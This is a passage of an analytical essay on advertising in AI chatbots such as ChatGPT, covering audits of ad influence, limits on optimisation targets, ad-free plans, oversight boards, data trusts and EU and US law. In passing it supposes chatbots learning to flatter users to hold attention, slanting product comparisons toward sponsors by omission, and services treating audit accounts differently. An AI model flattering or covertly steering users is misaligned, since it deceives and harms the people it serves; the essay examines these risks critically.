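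Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the answers were independent. If 8,300 answers in each group gave rates of 5.0% and 5.1%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −0.6 to 0.8 points, so ads could still have a small influence. Counting names would also miss the slanted answer, which names all three mattresses. Qiu and Mei note that existing measures of answer quality mostly miss omissions. So reviewers would have to record which product comes first and which complaints the chatbot mentions, again without knowing which accounts had ads.

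The test would miss an influence that reached every account, including those with ads off. A cooperating advertiser could help find it by starting and stopping its campaign in randomly chosen weeks. The company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently, so it shouldn't know the prompts in advance.

### Limiting what the software learns to maximise

Software rewarded for clicks or purchases might learn to show ads for luxury hotels to people who are upset. A chatbot rewarded for holding people's attention might learn to flatter them. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it has made no similar pledge about clicks. Advertisers can also ask it to optimise their campaigns for purchases.

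When OpenAI began selling ads by the click in April, Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, argued that advertisers could now compare the results of ChatGPT's ads directly with those of Google's and Meta's, and that OpenAI would have to change its product if its ads did worse. They may well be doing worse. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a ChatGPT ad click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser that wants Google's rate of return. One known account paid $1.72 per click. A single account is weak evidence about prices. OpenAI could also charge less, but it would then earn less.

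A complete ban on learning from clicks would probably make the ads worse for users as well, because clicks help show which ads are relevant. A narrower limit could exclude clicks from conversations where someone seems distressed, or give less credit for purchases that people return.

Such limits usually fail when a company switches to a similar target. If it can't maximise time spent, for example, it may maximise the number of messages instead. An outsider could hardly see this happen, but the company could reveal it by choosing ads for a small random group of users on relevance alone and letting an auditor compare their purchases, returns and complaints with everyone else's. If the other users bought more on average but returned most of the extra goods, the limit wouldn't be working.

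### Paying for chatbots without ads

An ad-free plan removes the problem only for people who pay for it. Most chatbot users don't, and Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* predicts that many never will. In a poll for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, only 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. Most users would therefore still see ads, including many of those least able to afford a bad purchase.

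Simply banning the ads might not help them. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, use an economic model of a chatbot company without competitors. Each user has a number θ between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value good answers. What the company can gain by serving a user depends on

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ)

Here F(θ) is the share of users who value answers less than θ, and f(θ) is the density of users around θ. The subtracted term reflects that improving a cheap plan makes people on expensive plans more likely to switch to it. If users are spread evenly, the formula becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for half of them. A company funded only by subscriptions would give that half no useful service, but ad revenue can make it worth serving some of them.

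In the same model, ads can make the middle plans worse. Premium users then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Limiting the number of ads can leave users as a group better off than either a ban or no limit. These results are a good reason not to assume that a ban would help poor users, but they don't show what the limit should be. The model also assumes that users take the harm from ads into account when they choose a plan, which they couldn't do if the influence were hidden.

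In the essay that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig first proposes a cross-subsidy. Businesses that use AI for valuable work once done by employees, such as writing property listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telecom companies already pay into a similar fund, which keeps phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for people on low incomes. If only one AI company added the surcharge, its business customers could move to a rival, so the scheme probably needs a law that covers all AI companies. The scheme would fail if the money didn't reach free users. Signs of this would be the spending shown in the company's accounts, a shrinking message allowance or the return of ads.

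### A binding board and a data trust

Hitzig's second proposal accepts advertising but takes some decisions away from the company. A board of independent experts and user representatives would make binding decisions about which conversational data the company could use for targeted ads, what counted as a major policy change and what users were told. She cites large German companies, where workers can hold up to half the seats on the supervisory board, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content moderation Meta has to follow.

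A board could have stopped the recipe-chat ad before it ran. The board would slow the company down and cost money, and its members would need technical help to understand the ad software. Neither precedent fits very well. German workers know a good deal about their own workplace, whereas users can't see how a company chooses their ads. Meta's board rules on posts, and Hitzig acknowledges that critics doubt how effective it is. A chatbot board could fail in the same way if the company decided which questions reached it. To expose this, the board could publish every change it was asked to approve, and auditors could compare that list with the changes the company made.

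Her third proposal is to place users' data with a trust or cooperative that has a legal duty to act in their interests. She points to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that holds its members' health records in encrypted form and lets each member accept or refuse individual research requests. An elected ethics board also reviews the requests. Placing the data with such a body would address the danger of one company owning both the private archive and the business that profits from it.

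Advertising would be harder to manage this way than research. A member can consider a few studies a year, but not every ad auction, so the trust would have to set general rules. A chatbot also needs some of the data to give good answers, and the company could keep what it learned while answering. Low turnout would be a warning sign, because a small group might then approve uses that most members would reject. Another would be ads that matched information the trust had never released.

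### What the law prohibits

Existing law already covers some of these dangers, but regulators have to prove different things under each rule.

| Rule | What a regulator has to prove |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques were meant to distort someone's behaviour, or did so, by appreciably impairing an informed decision. The resulting decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
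| EU AI Act, vulnerability | The system exploited someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort behaviour, or with that effect, causing or being reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A misleading or aggressive practice was likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made |
| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform chose an ad by profiling someone with sensitive data, or by profiling someone it was reasonably certain was a minor |
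| US law on deception | A claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choice |
| US law on unfairness | A practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh |

The bans in the AI Act have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission contrasted manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge it. The Commission added that lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions and that personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts make the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

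Significant harm may be the hardest part to prove. The supplement ad that reached Carol at two in the morning might count as a manipulative technique, but a $30 bottle of pills is hardly a significant harm unless it keeps her from seeing a doctor. The loan ad is a better candidate for the second ban. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in serious money trouble. A regulator would still need the company's records to connect Carol's debts to the choice of the ad.

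The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm, so it suits the slanted answer better. It prohibits hiding the commercial purpose of a practice when this is likely to affect a consumer's decision. Under the directive, knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement is also a sign of an aggressive practice. This could apply to an ad the company held back until Carol sounded frightened. Experiments like the one on books could help show that a practice changes decisions, although they can't show what any particular person would have done.

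The Digital Services Act's limits on advertising are easier to apply, because a regulator doesn't have to prove that an ad persuaded anyone. However, they cover only online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public. A private chat doesn't clearly fit that definition. Instagram does, but Meta has excluded EU users from ads based on AI chats. The EU's data protection law applies to chatbots whether or not they count as online platforms, and generally requires explicit consent before a company uses health data for advertising.

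Accuracy rules would miss much of the remaining danger. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators focus on factual correctness and neglect how fluent, apparently reliable text can misdirect people. The selective mattress comparison, in which every statement was true, is an example.

The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the gaps, because the Commission has been considering rules on manipulative design and unfair personalisation. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties on chatbot companies in December 2026.

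In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Its 2015 policy on ads that look like independent content would cover a paid recommendation presented as the chatbot's own advice. Breaking a public promise can also be deceptive. In 2023, the FTC ordered the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, after alleging that it had shared users' health data for advertising despite promising to keep it private. OpenAI could face a similar case if its pledge that ads do not influence answers turned out to be false.

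American protection for minors is narrower. Federal privacy law requires parental consent before online services knowingly collect personal information from children under 13, so it does not cover most teenagers. Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in 2026 that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

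Sunstein's proposed right against manipulation would go further than the law on deception, since people can be manipulated without being told anything false. He argues that some manipulators are in effect thieves because they take people's money without real consent. But he recognises that a general ban could be vague and too broad, so he suggests starting with particular practices. Lawmakers might, for example, prohibit companies from using signs of distress to time ads. A regulator would then have to prove only that the company used those signs, which it could do from the company's records, and not that Carol would otherwise have kept her money.

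### Will the promises last?

Until such laws exist, users depend heavily on companies' promises. Hitzig argues that Facebook gradually abandoned its early promises of user control over data because its advertising business rewarded engagement. Privacy International adds that Google's search results and Instagram also began without ads. In November 2024, it advised readers not to rely on OpenAI's stated lack of interest in advertising, and OpenAI later adopted ads.

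The financial pressure is large. OpenAI reported that its ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, which is less than a dollar for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Battelle writes that OpenAI hopes to build a $100 billion advertising business in less than four years. That would take more than $80 per user if the number of users stayed the same. OpenAI could get closer by adding users, advertisers and countries, but showing more ads and making them more persuasive would also help. *Advertising Will Change AI*, written by dfewer for a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, with much more money than the user.

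OpenAI has worded some of its commitments more firmly than others. It promises "always" to offer a way to avoid ads, and when the ads began, it listed independent answers and private conversations among the things that would always remain true. Its pledge about time spent is only in the present tense, so OpenAI could drop it without breaking its word.

Defenders reply that users would leave a company they no longer trusted. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that OpenAI's advertising leaders say they rank trust above revenue. Quartz reports that a rival, Perplexity, began to withdraw from advertising because its executives feared that ads would make users "start doubting everything". People who dislike ads can also switch to Claude, although Forrester expects Anthropic to carry ads eventually too.

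The evidence on whether users would leave is mixed. In Forrester's poll of 409 people who use AI to answer questions, 83% said they would keep using free versions after ads arrived. They were responding to the idea of ads, though, and might react more strongly to a broken promise. Facebook kept growing for years after it broke its promises, but its users would have had to leave their friends behind. Chatbot users can try another chatbot in a minute, though years of saved chats may make some reluctant to switch.

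Fear of losing trust also restrains a company only when users can see what has changed. Someone would soon notice if OpenAI put unlabelled ads in the middle of its answers, and newspapers would report it. But if ChatGPT began to mention slightly more complaints about a sponsor's rivals, Carol would see an ordinary comparison of mattresses. In the book experiment, readers rated the persuasive chatbot as highly as the one that only placed sponsored books first.

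Commercial self-interest is therefore a fairly good reason to expect ads to stay labelled, but a much weaker reason to expect answers to stay independent. OpenAI could make its promise of independent answers easier to believe by letting outsiders run the test with ads on and off, and by agreeing beforehand that they may publish whatever they find.
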